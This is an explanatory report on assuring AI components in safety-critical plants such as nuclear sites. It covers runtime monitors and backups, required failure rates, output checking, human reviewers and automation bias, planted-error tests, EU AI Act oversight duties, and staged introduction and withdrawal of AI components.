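In one test, a strong push began to topple the pole while the network was in control. The monitor switched to the backup, which rebalanced the pole. The monitor then returned control to the network.

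*Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) lists three claims a designer must support for this arrangement. The monitor must transfer control before the system becomes unsafe, the backup must then be able to keep the system safe, and neither the AI nor the monitor may interfere with the backup. The pendulum experiment supports these claims to different degrees.

Nesti and colleagues divided the computer into two isolated parts to protect the backup. The network ran in one, and only the other could read the sensors and drive the motor. They tested whether the backup could recover the pole by simulating many starting points at the edge of the estimated region, varying the properties of the pendulum by 5%. The backup never failed in these simulations, but they acknowledge that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

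The monitor is less certain to act in time. One bad command could in principle push the pole beyond recovery before the next check, so the monitor should check the predicted next state instead of the current one. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction because computing time was limited and the problem had never occurred in their experiments. That is reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, but a safety case would need either the prediction or a proof that no single command could push the pole that far. The slowest of 10,000 measured control cycles took 3.976 of the available 4 milliseconds, which leaves little room for a delay.

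The F-16 tests used a gradual version of the same idea. The system constantly calculated whether the aircraft could still make a level 180-degree turn without breaking any limits. As the answer came closer to no, it mixed more of the turn into the pilot's command:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

Here λ is about 0 well inside the limits and rises to 1 at the edge. During one flight, the system kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet even though the pilot tried to fly past both limits.

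Singletary and colleagues report success in all 14 test scenarios, flown over five flights in September 2024. The system supervised a human pilot, not an AI, but its mathematical guarantee is the same whoever issues the commands. That guarantee relies on a simplified model of the aircraft that ignores wind. The tests alone are modest evidence, because even if they had been a random sample of real use, 14 successes would only rule out failure probabilities above about 19% at 95% confidence.

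### The effect of an unknown failure rate on the monitor

The less an operator knows about an AI component's failures, the more reliable its monitor has to be. Suppose an AI component commands 10,000 robot moves a year, and a monitor fails to stop 1 dangerous move in 1,000. If the component were known to produce one dangerous move a year, about one would get past the monitor every 1,000 years. But if every move may be dangerous, up to 10 a year could get past it.

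If the site makes 10,000 moves a year and can accept one dangerous move in 10,000 years, the monitor may fail only once in 100 million moves. Two barriers that each fail once in 1,000 moves would not be enough, because even if they failed independently, one dangerous move would get past both every 100 years on average.

| Potentially dangerous moves per year | Average number that a 1-in-1,000 monitor lets through | Failure probability needed for one in 10,000 years |
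|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 years | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 10 a year | 1 in 100 million |

IEC 61508 makes a related distinction based on how often a safety function has to act. If it has to act no more than once a year, it is in low-demand mode, and engineers state its reliability as an average probability of dangerous failure on demand. The strictest band for this mode runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. If it has to act more often, it is in high-demand mode, and engineers state how often it fails dangerously per hour. A monitor that may have to stop 10,000 moves a year belongs in high-demand mode, so a designer cannot simply reuse the failure probability of a shutdown system that acts once a year.

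The two modes use different measures because a broken monitor matters sooner when demands are frequent. If a relay breaks in a system that acts once a year, a routine test may find the fault before anyone needs the relay. With 10,000 moves spread evenly over a year, the next move comes within 53 minutes, so the accident rate depends largely on how often the monitor breaks. One accident in 10,000 years corresponds to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, near the demanding end of the third of the standard's four integrity levels.

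That hourly figure is suitable for breakdowns but not for gaps in the monitor's rule. For example, a rule that ignores the length of the tool in the gripper will fail whenever a long tool comes too close to the wall, even if all the equipment works. For such gaps, the limit of 1 in 100 million moves still applies. Testing would take about 300 million representative moves without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rule meets this limit, or 30,000 years at the robot's normal pace. The rule therefore has to be simple enough for engineers to analyse every case.

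It may be easier to reduce the number of possible dangerous moves. If a mechanical stop keeps the arm away from the wall except during 100 transfers a year, the monitor's required failure probability is 1 in 1 million, which is a hundred times less strict than without the stop.

AI can also increase the demands on existing protection, as in the earlier turbine example. Where a plant has an independent safety function, Winther and Fredriksen recommend adding a monitor that returns control to the plant's existing controller before that function has to act. In *Artificial Intelligence and Functional Safety*, Wiggins and Hume advise designers to ask whether the demands could overwhelm the protection. They add that if a component keeps learning in use, the rate of demands may change, so any assumption about that rate is valid only for a limited time.

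### Checking the answer instead of the method

An AI component that is usually wrong can be acceptable if conventional software reliably rejects its bad proposals, as in NCC Group's earlier example of AI-generated designs. The designer then needs evidence that the software's check works, and much less evidence about how the AI found the answer.

When good outputs are rare, a check must reject bad ones very reliably. Suppose 1 in 100 AI-generated designs is good, and a simulation accepts every good design but also 1% of the bad ones. From 10,000 designs, it will accept 100 good ones and 99 bad ones, so almost half of the accepted designs are bad. If it wrongly accepts only 1 in 10,000 bad designs, about one of the 101 accepted designs will be bad.

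When nobody knows how often the AI is right, the designer has to allow for the possibility that every proposal is bad, and so has to limit the number of attempts as well. If a simulation wrongly accepts 1 in 10,000 bad designs, it has about a 10% chance of accepting at least one in 1,000 attempts. The risk is higher if the AI searches for the best simulated score, because it may settle on designs for which the simulation's errors are largest. A physical test of the chosen design can reveal such errors.

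An operator can check an AI's plan for a robot by running the whole sequence on a digital twin. The result applies only if the real situation matches the simulated one. If someone moves a waste drum 10 cm after the simulation, a path that was clear may lead to a collision. Before starting, the robot's control system should therefore measure the positions of nearby objects again, using sensors independent of the AI, and reject the plan if anything has moved too far.

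The 2023 participants also suggested that a site operator could qualify the output of the robotic glovebox instead of its process. For example, weighing and measuring each finished item could show that the item is acceptable, but not that the robot had avoided harm while making it.

Some answers are as hard to check as to produce. To confirm that a pipe has no cracks, someone has to inspect it, which is the work the AI was meant to save. A simulation of the pipe would not help, because it would not include a crack that nobody had found.

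### Lost usefulness and the time to intervene

Limits and monitors can prevent harm without making the system useful. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) describes tests of an untrained drone controller in narrow mazes. Every flight hit a wall when there was no safety filter. Adding the filter prevented all collisions, but no flight reached its goal. Training the controller with the filter improved its progress, but in one example the network still accelerated towards a bend and needed the filter to correct it. An AI trained this way may need its protection often, and the designer has to include those interventions in the demand rate.

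A filter may also provide little protection. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) simulated about 65 delivery drones that used a learned controller to keep at least 100 metres apart. They distorted the satellite navigation data so that position readings could be wrong by up to 60 metres along each axis. Overriding the controller's actions with a hand-written safety rule made almost no difference. Giving the controller the most dangerous traffic positions consistent with the data, and letting it choose its own response, reduced near-collisions by 90%.

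Zongo and Wei conclude that correcting the inputs of a controller that has learned to behave safely can be better than overriding its actions. A separate limit is still needed when the uncertainty is undetermined, because their method relied on a controller that already had almost no near-collisions when given accurate data. The result shows that designers need to test whether a filter prevents accidents, not just whether it follows its rule.

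Much of the lost usefulness comes from the time needed to intervene. Suppose a robotic arm moves towards a wall at speed *v*, the monitor and brakes take time *t* to respond, and the arm then slows at a rate *a*. The distance it needs to stop is

*vt* + *v*²/2*a*

With *v* = 0.5 metres per second, *t* = 0.1 seconds and *a* = 2.5 metres per second squared, the arm travels 5 cm before braking and 5 cm while braking, so it needs 10 cm to stop. At 1 metre per second, it needs 30 cm. In a containment one metre wide, keeping 30 cm clear at each wall would leave only 40 cm of working space. The designer can recover some space by reducing the permitted speed near the walls.

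A monitor that acts too early stops safe moves. If it stops 1% of 10,000 safe moves a year, staff have to deal with 100 stops. If each takes half an hour, they lose 50 hours of work and may be tempted to widen the limits or switch the monitor off. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues also warn that frequent recovery actions reduce confidence in the system's stability.

The system also needs a safe fallback after the monitor acts. The pendulum's backup could do the whole job, but NCC Group considers such a backup unlikely for most AI components, because if a conventional system could do the same work, the operator would use it instead of the AI. A backup can be less capable if it only has to reach a safe state, for example by having the glovebox arm set down its open container before stopping.

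If no automatic backup can reach a safe state, the monitor has to hand over to a person, who needs time to understand the situation before acting. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) requires its alerts to predict a violation early enough for the test pilot to abort the manoeuvre. Suppose a process becomes unsafe 60 seconds after a fault, a person needs 40 seconds to respond, and the equipment then needs another 15. The monitor has to raise the alarm within 5 seconds of the fault. If it cannot, the designer has to slow the process down or not let the AI make that decision.

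## Human review of the output

When no equipment can detect wrong outputs, the designer may ask a person to review the outputs. A reviewer can use information that the AI lacks, such as that someone moved a camera yesterday. But reviewers also miss errors, and an operator who relies on reviewers needs to know how many they miss.

### What review has to achieve

Let *p* be the AI component's failure probability and *d* the share of its errors that reviewers catch before they cause harm. The proportion of outputs that are wrong and get past the review is then

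*p*(1 − *d*)

If the AI is wrong 5% of the time (*p*) and reviewers catch 90% of its errors (*d*), undetected errors make up 0.5% of outputs. When *p* is undetermined, the operator has to allow for the possibility that every output is wrong, and can only claim that undetected errors make up at most 1 − *d* of outputs, or 10% in this example. This limit depends entirely on *d*, so the operator has to measure *d*.

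An error that a reviewer notices can still cause harm. NCC Group distinguishes first suspecting an error from confirming it, reporting it to someone who can act, and stopping it from doing more harm. If reviewers notice 90% of errors, report 90% of those they notice, and colleagues act in time on 90% of the reports, then *d* is only 73%.

Reviewers can also reject correct outputs. If they replace a share *f* of the correct outputs with wrong answers, the final proportion of wrong answers is

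*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

With *p* = 1%, *d* = 90% and *f* = 2%, this comes to about 2.1%, roughly twice the AI's own error rate. The designer can avoid most of this harm by making rejection lead to a safe action, such as a normal inspection. A wrong rejection then wastes some effort but does not put a wrong answer into use.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

To measure *d*, the operator can mix known errors into the reviewers' normal work and count how many they catch. Airport security staff face a similar test when their X-ray machines add images of fictional weapons to real bags. For an AI component, the test could work as follows:

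1. Testers collect wrong outputs that the component has actually produced, on cases where they know the true answer.
2. Someone outside the review team mixes these into the normal flow of outputs and keeps a private list of them.
3. The reviewers work at their usual speed with their usual information, without knowing which outputs are planted.
4. After each decision on a planted output, the test organiser removes it before anyone can act on it.
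5. The organiser counts an error as caught only if the reviewer's response would have prevented the harm. The organiser also counts how many correct outputs the reviewers rejected.

The failure-free test formula applies here, with each missed error counted as a failure. If reviewers catch 59 planted errors out of 59, the operator can claim with 95% confidence that *d* is at least 95%, because a team that caught only 95% of errors would have a 4.8% chance of catching all 59. Claiming 99% requires catching 299 out of 299. The operator can also decide beforehand to allow one miss, but a claim of 95% then requires 93 planted errors.

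The result is valid only for errors like those planted. If testers invent the errors, they may choose obvious ones, such as a pipe wall with a negative thickness, whereas the component's real errors look plausible. Even a collection of real errors can be too easy to catch if it contains only the ones that somebody noticed. Testers can reduce this bias by running the component on specimens whose condition they know from other evidence and planting every error it makes.

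Different kinds of error also need separate counts. If the 59 planted errors include about 15 of each of four kinds, catching all 15 of one kind supports a claimed catch rate of only 82% for that kind. Reviewers need separate counts too, because one careful reviewer's result is no evidence about a colleague on the night shift. The planted errors therefore have to go to every reviewer, during the hours they normally work.

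### Why people miss rare errors

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures of objects. The volunteers missed a far larger share of the tools when few of the pictures contained one.

| Pictures containing a tool | Tools missed | Misses per 10,000 pictures |
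|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 350 |
| 10% | 16% | 160 |
| 1% | 30% | 30 |

When tools were rare, the volunteers gave up searching sooner. Wolfe and colleagues published later experiments in 2007 as *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*. They concluded that people could still tell targets from other objects but needed more evidence before reporting one.

The effect also appears among experts. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half had cancer, they missed 12%. The session also differed from normal work in other ways, but the result is consistent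 with the laboratory experiments.

Checking an AI's output differs from searching a picture, so these figures will not carry over exactly, but reviewers will probably also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. A test with many planted errors would then overstate the share that reviewers catch in normal work. Suppose an operator believes that an AI component is wrong 1% of the time, and tests the reviewers with a batch in which half the outputs are wrong. If the reviewers behaved like Wolfe's volunteers, they would catch 93% of the errors in the test, and the operator would expect 0.07% of outputs to be undetected errors. In normal work they would catch only 70%, so the actual figure would be 0.3%, more than four times as high.

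Reviewers may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, but this has less effect on a claim about the total number of undetected errors. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of errors in a test where 1% of outputs are wrong. If the AI's real error rate is below 1%, fewer than 1% of outputs can be undetected errors, even if the reviewers catch none. If the real rate is higher and the reviewers catch at least the same share of errors as in the test, at most 5% of outputs are undetected errors. The 5% limit therefore holds at any error rate, unless there are too many errors for the reviewers to keep up. The stronger claim that review removes 95% of errors holds only where errors are at least as common as in the test.

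At a realistic rate of one planted error per 100 outputs, a test with 59 planted errors needs 5,900 outputs, which would take a team that reviews 40 a day about five months. Planting an error in one of every ten outputs would shorten the test to 15 days, but the reviewers would see errors ten times as often and might pay closer attention. An operator who chooses the higher rate should keep planting errors at that rate permanently, because the measured *d* may not hold once the planting stops.

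Permanent planting of known errors may also improve the review. Wolfe and colleagues found that several attempts to correct people's caution about reporting rare targets failed, but that short retraining periods with frequent targets and immediate feedback worked. An operator could start each shift with ten minutes of such practice, using the component's past errors.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output over their own evidence or judgement. Unlike the effect of rare errors, it can occur even when errors are common.

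*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured this bias in 27 radiologists. They classified 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
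| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is effectively *d* for these errors. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists let more than half of the wrong suggestions through. They were also wrong on about 18% of the cases with correct suggestions. If 30% of suggestions are wrong, putting both figures into the formula above gives a final error rate of about 29% for the most experienced group and 38% for the least experienced. Review by the least experienced group would therefore have left more errors than accepting every suggestion. The radiologists always saw a suggestion, so the experiment did not measure how they would have done without one.

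Training people about AI does not reliably stop its errors from misleading them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each worked through six written cases and could consult a model's recommendations. Half saw the recommendations unaltered, and the other half saw deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The trial was small and used written cases, but the physicians were free to ignore the model and use other resources.

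Nuclear operators may be especially prone to this bias because, as CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC explain, they learn to trust their control panels, which are reliable and predictable. They can memorise the logic circuits and compare instruments, so they can usually tell when something is wrong. An AI component offers few such clues. The regulators warn that people may stop monitoring an AI because it usually works well, and then no longer provide an effective backup.

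### When people and AI do better together

Review can also help, but whether the evidence as a whole shows a benefit depends on the comparison. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combining the two tended to improve results when people were better than the AI and worsen them when the AI was better.

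An operator who cannot determine an AI's uncertainty does not know which case applies. The comparison also uses average performance, but a safety review may be meant only to catch dangerous outputs. Reviewers who reject many good outputs but catch nearly all the dangerous ones could lower the average score and still make the system safer. Measuring *d* separately for dangerous errors is therefore more useful to the operator than the average result from other people's experiments.

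Language models have improved people's performance in some trials. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 92 physicians to manage written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with the model scored 6.5 percentage points higher, spent about two minutes longer on each case, and did about as well as the model alone. The trial provides evidence that good advice helps, but the researchers did not plant errors to test whether the physicians would catch bad advice.

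The largest success comes from breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial, whose first results Lång and colleagues published in 2023, compared two ways of reading mammograms from about 80,000 women. In the standard method, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, an AI scored the risk of cancer, one radiologist read each scan, and a second read only the scans with the highest scores. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.1 without it, with similar rates of false alarms and 44% fewer readings.

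The trial's later results, published in 2026, compared cancers that came to light between screening rounds, because finding more cancers early does not prove that fewer dangerous ones are missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without, so the new arrangement was no worse by this measure. The trial measured the whole arrangement and did not separate out *d*. Such a measurement can give an operator even better evidence, but it requires many cases and a way to discover what everyone missed, and few nuclear applications have either.

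### Designing a review that catches errors

A reviewer who forms an opinion before seeing the AI's output has something to compare it with. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer on the task. Judging first may therefore lead reviewers to reject more correct outputs as well as more wrong ones, which is worthwhile if rejection leads to a safe action.

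Whether the reviewer or the AI goes first matters less in some settings. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a trial with 70 clinicians, compared showing a language model's diagnosis before or after the clinician made their own. Average accuracy was 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the clinician did, which was not a significant difference. With conventional resources, it was 75%. The model alone scored 90%, so agreeing with it was usually the right choice. An operator has more reason to ask the reviewer to go first when the AI component might often be wrong.

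In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people were asked to choose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of AI suggestions. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they had to decide first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it than when they received it immediately with an explanation. They also liked these procedures less, so an operator should not judge a review procedure by how much reviewers like it.

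A reviewer needs the original data and, where possible, a measurement that the AI component did not use. If the component selects three images from an inspection and classifies the structure as sound, a reviewer who sees only those images cannot find a crack in the fourth. An explanation from the AI is a poor substitute. NCC Group considers current AI technologies unable to give a meaningful reason for a particular output, and it recommends logs, links to the underlying data and a way to return to an earlier trusted state. Reviewers should also know about recent changes to the system so that they can look for the effects.

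**Time and workload.** A reviewer who receives 400 outputs in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes 10 minutes, the reviewer can check at most 48 outputs, or 12%. Even if those checks catch 95% of the errors in those outputs, the review catches only 11.4% of all errors. To check everything, the operator needs nine reviewers. Otherwise, it has to reduce the number of outputs or treat the unchecked ones as unreviewed when deciding what they may influence. The operator can test whether fewer reviewers are enough by planting errors in the outputs and having reviewers work at their normal speed.

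**Second readers.** If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors independently, only 4% of errors will get past both. But if each still misses 20%, 10% of errors fool every reviewer, and the remaining misses are independent, about 11% will get past both. The second reader should not see the first one's verdict, because people can defer to a colleague as easily as to an AI. Giving the second reader different evidence, or choosing one with a different specialism, can reduce the share of errors that fool both. The operator should measure how many errors the pair misses together instead of multiplying their separate miss rates.

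**Competence.** NCC Group expects reviewers to be able, in a sense, to do the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools, and to understand the AI component's limits and the data it uses. For a language model, this includes how it can misread an ambiguous question. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC add that training may need to cover how to recognise an AI failure, take control from the AI and restore it afterwards. They also suggest keeping a minimum level of qualification for jobs that AI supports. Even a qualified reviewer can lose skill over the years if the AI does most of the work.

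### Distrust and the authority to overrule

Participants in the 2023 trial wanted users to begin with a "spirit of distrust" and to challenge the AI's output where appropriate. They considered reviewers' competence alongside the responsibilities of duly authorised persons, the staff a UK nuclear site appoints to control operations that could affect safety. ONR and the Environment Agency also report a worry that operators may eventually have to justify overruling the AI. Participants called this a difficult area because people tend to trust technology.

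Distrust is a sensible starting point when nobody knows how often a component is wrong, but it may not last, because every correct output gives the reviewer a reason to relax. The radiologists in the mammography experiment had seen only ten correct suggestions before the errors began. Regularly planting errors also helps with this problem, because it gives reviewers fresh reasons to look carefully.

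Reviewers can also distrust an AI too much. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that people may second-guess everything an AI does. A reviewer who rejects every output catches every wrong one (*d* = 100%) but makes the AI useless. The operator therefore wants reviewers to distrust wrong outputs more than correct ones, and whether they do depends more on the evidence they have than on their attitude.

Requiring reviewers to justify overruling an output could make human review ineffective. If accepting an output takes one click and rejecting it takes an hour of paperwork and a meeting with a manager, a reviewer with a vague doubt will probably accept it. Yet that doubt may be the only sign of an error. NCC Group wants operators to raise such concerns even if an investigation later finds no fault.

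One solution is to require more justification for removing a precaution than for adding one. Reviewers should be able to order an inspection at once, without giving a reason, when the AI has cleared a weld, but they should need evidence and a second person's agreement to cancel an inspection that the AI has requested. Where extra precautions can cause harm, as with inspections that add to radiation doses, the operator can set a limit above which reviewers must explain their requests.

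The organisation can still learn from overruled outputs by examining them later. It should examine a random sample of accepted outputs just as closely, or reviewers will learn that only disagreement attracts attention. Managers also need to protect reviewers whose caution proves unnecessary, because a written right to overrule the AI may have little effect without that protection.

### What the EU AI Act requires

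Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission text, as amended to July 2026) requires that people be able to oversee the systems the Act classes as high-risk effectively when those systems are in use. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The company that supplies the system must either build these measures in or identify measures for the user to put in place.

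The supplier must provide the system in a way that enables the people who oversee it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- understand its capabilities and limitations, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state

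For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law may waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate.

These duties do not apply yet. The 2026 amendments postponed them from 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. The Act is EU law, so an operator whose system is supplied and used only in the UK does not have to comply with it, but can still use the five abilities as a checklist.

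The list doesn't specify how many errors overseers must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that defining when oversight is effective, or when overseers recognise automation bias, remains a challenge. Wrong advice lowered the scores of physicians in the Pakistani trial even though their training should have made them aware of this bias. A system could therefore have every feature on the list while its overseers missed most of its errors. A planted-error test would provide some evidence of how many they catch.

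NCC Group cites Article 14 of the Act for three levels of oversight: human-in-command, human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop. Article 14 uses none of these terms. They appear in the European Commission's non-binding *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which an expert group wrote in 2019, before the Act existed. The guidelines also define the terms differently from NCC Group.

| Term | NCC Group's description | The guidelines' definition |
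|---|---|---|
| Human-in-command | The AI acts only on request and performs only specified tasks | People oversee the AI's overall activity, including its wider effects, and decide when and how to use it |
| Human-in-the-loop | A person mediates all or key decisions | A person can intervene in every decision cycle |
| Human-on-the-loop | A person supervises and intervenes when necessary | People can intervene during design and monitor the system in operation |

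The mistake matters if someone uses a label as proof of compliance, because calling a system "human-in-the-loop" does not show that its overseers understand its limits or can stop it safely, as Article 14 requires. The terms can still help designers discuss who does what. datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open data portal, stresses that the terms describe different ways for people to intervene and are not interchangeable. NCC Group considers human-in-the-loop the most realistic form of oversight for nuclear uses, with human-in-command for more critical uses or while an AI system is new. It adds that human-in-the-loop may not suit rapid decisions or large volumes of data, which are often the reasons for using AI.

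### Does review mainly shift the blame?

Some critics argue that human review does more to protect organisations than to prevent harm. Elish (2019) calls the reviewer a "moral crumple zone", because that person absorbs the blame for a failure as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. NCC Group similarly warns that organisations often introduce a human in the loop as a "liability sink" and then expect that person to resolve AI problems that are hard to explain or even notice.

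If the reviewer with 72 seconds per output misses a cracked pipe and it later fails, for example, the records will show who approved the output. They may not show that the reviewer never had time to look at the original images, or that a manager had chosen the staffing level. Investigators who look only at the approval will blame the reviewer, who had the least control over the risk.

Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt flawed systems. If he is right, a weak review can be worse than none, because without a review the operator would have had to restrict the AI or protect against its errors in another way.

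The reply is that these criticisms apply to reviews that nobody has shown to work. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, distinguishes meaningful oversight, which improves the quality of decisions, from a "merely procedural formality". It calls oversight effective when the oversight has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm. Under that definition, an operator has to produce evidence of the effect, for example with the planted-error test. Green's own proposal is similar, since he wants organisations to show that oversight works before they rely on it.

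Whether a review works and who is responsible when it fails are separate questions. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that people working with AI face an unavoidable trade-off between responsibility and explainability. A reviewer who only approves or rejects a final answer is easy to hold responsible, but may know little about how the AI reached it. If the reviewer and the AI exchange questions and partial answers throughout the task, it is harder to establish who made the decision.

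An operator can reduce the unfairness by assigning responsibilities before the system goes into use. Reviewers can be responsible for following the procedure and reporting their doubts. Managers should be responsible for staffing, information and the measured value of *d*, because only they can change them. The operator of a nuclear site must still show that risks are ALARP, and cannot pass that duty to an employee by asking for a signature. If tests show that reviewers miss too many errors, and better conditions do not help, the operator should treat the output as unreviewed and restrict what it may influence.

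## Staged introduction, changes and withdrawal

An AI component in a plant may encounter conditions its developers never tested, and reviewers may not yet know what its errors look like. Operators can limit the harm by giving the component little influence at first. Typically, it runs alongside the existing process without affecting it, then advises, then acts under supervision, and may finally receive wider authority. Many components should never reach the last stage, because good results alone do not justify a larger role than the designer's analysis permits.

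### Extra protection in early operation

ONR's second sandbox supports this approach. Four nuclear companies took part. Two were interested in reading weld radiographs and two in characterising waste, which covered both the sludge and the sorting projects. All the models learn from labelled examples and do not change during use. ONR found no fundamental reason for the ideas to conflict with existing regulation, but whether they meet safety requirements will depend on their detailed design. The findings come from seven months of discussion, not from tests of the components. ONR plans to review the projects' progress after a year.

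ONR accepts that a new technology may increase uncertainty for a time. It suggests that operators may need extra protection during commissioning and early operation, until they understand the risks better. For example, during the early months of automated waste sorting, staff could measure how often the component selects the wrong items or misses the right ones. If the results showed that some controls were unnecessarily strict, the operator could relax them.

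If a sorting line has no room for a second detector, the operator cannot add one when the component does worse than expected. ONR therefore advises operators to consider from the start how much flexibility to build in.

Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the whole UK nuclear industry. It recommends starting with simpler, less critical systems and using the experience to assess harder ones. Adelard thinks the industry is early in the first of three phases, which deals with research gaps. It expects regulators to accept the first AI systems in the second phase, for uses that need only low reliability.

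### Running silently

In a silent trial, the component processes real inputs and the system stores its outputs, but decision-makers don't see them. The existing process continues unchanged, so wrong outputs do no harm. Hiding the outputs also keeps them from influencing the inspectors whose decisions they are compared with.

Suppose a silent trial covers the 1,000 welds from the earlier example. Inspectors find 18 of the 20 defects, and the component flags the same 18 welds. The two agree on every weld, but both missed the other two defects. If there were 40 defects and both missed 22, the trial would produce the same records, but the component's detection rate would be 45% instead of 90%.

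High agreement can also result from most welds being sound. A component that called every weld sound would agree with the inspectors on 982 of the 1,000.

Disagreements are more informative if someone investigates them. Suppose the component and the inspectors each find 18 real defects, 16 of which are the same, so together they have found 20. If they miss defects independently, a standard estimate of the total is 18 × 18 / 16, or about 20, which suggests they have missed almost none. But both examine the same radiographs, so both would miss a crack that barely shows on film, and the estimate would not include it.

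To learn about defects that both missed, testers need other evidence, such as the results of cutting open a random sample of the 980 welds that both passed. The sample has to be large, because even if 100 welds all proved sound, the other 880 could still contain as many as 27 defects at 95% confidence. Specimens with known defects can provide more evidence for less work, as long as the defects resemble real ones.

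The evidence needed to move to the next stage depends on what the advice could change. If it can only add inspections, the operator needs to know that the component finds some defects that inspectors miss, that false alarms are manageable and that it works with the plant's equipment. A silent trial can show all of this. If the advice could cancel inspections, the operator also needs an upper limit on the share of defective welds that the component would exempt from inspection. Agreement with inspectors cannot establish that limit.

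A supplier's test results are not enough. Participants in the 2023 trial by ONR and the Environment Agency noted that lighting and temperature can affect performance, so tests normally done at the factory may have to take place on site. The component should go back to development if it often receives inputs outside its operating envelope or repeatedly misses a known type of defect.

Silent trials are less informative about components that control equipment. A person steering a robotic arm corrects small deviations, so a component running silently only receives data from positions that a person would reach. Once the component is in control, a small error could move the arm to an unfamiliar position, where the component may make a larger error. Testers need to let it control a simulated or well-contained arm before relying on the results.

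### Advising

At this stage people see the outputs, so the operator can find out how they respond. The main evidence for moving to the next stage is the share of dangerous planted errors that reviewers catch, together with independent checks of the cases where reviewers and the component disagreed.

A high acceptance rate is poor evidence that the component is right, because reviewers who accept 98% of its advice may have stopped checking it. A year without accidents also proves little if the existing inspections would have prevented them anyway.

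Advice can also distort the evidence used to evaluate it. If inspectors look harder at the welds that the component flags, they will find more defects there and fewer elsewhere, which makes the component seem better than it is. The operator can reduce this effect by choosing a random 5% of welds for inspectors to examine without seeing the advice.

The operator should return the component to silent running if the reviewers' measured catch rate falls below the agreed limit or an independent check finds a serious error that the reviewers accepted.

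### Acting under supervision

At this stage the component acts, and people or equipment can stop it. To judge whether it could do more, the operator has to count the errors these safeguards caught as well as those that caused harm.

Suppose an AI component sorts 3,000 items, a gamma detector checks every one, and no item ends up in the wrong category. If the detector caught 12 mistakes, the AI component was wrong on 0.4% of items. At that rate, a line handling 10,000 items a year without the detector would put about 40 in the wrong category. The trial therefore supports continuing with the detector, not removing it.

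A small number of human interventions is also weak evidence of safety. If a supervisor stops a robot three times in 1,000 moves, there may have been only three dangerous moves, or there may have been thirty and the supervisor noticed three. To estimate how many were missed, someone who was not supervising can check recordings of a random sample of moves.

The first step in withdrawing an AI component should be automatic. ONR and the Environment Agency want monitors to be able to put a component into a safe or slow mode when it exceeds its defined limits. If a harmful output gets past one layer of protection, the component should go back to only giving advice while staff investigate, even if a second layer stopped the output.

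### Wider authority

Wider authority could mean less review, faster movement, more kinds of material or control of more equipment. The operator should make only one of these changes at a time, or it will be hard to tell which one caused a new problem. An early idea for the robotic glovebox in the 2023 trial was that the AI would learn from an operator, then work under the operator's supervision, and finally run by itself within limits that do not rely on AI.

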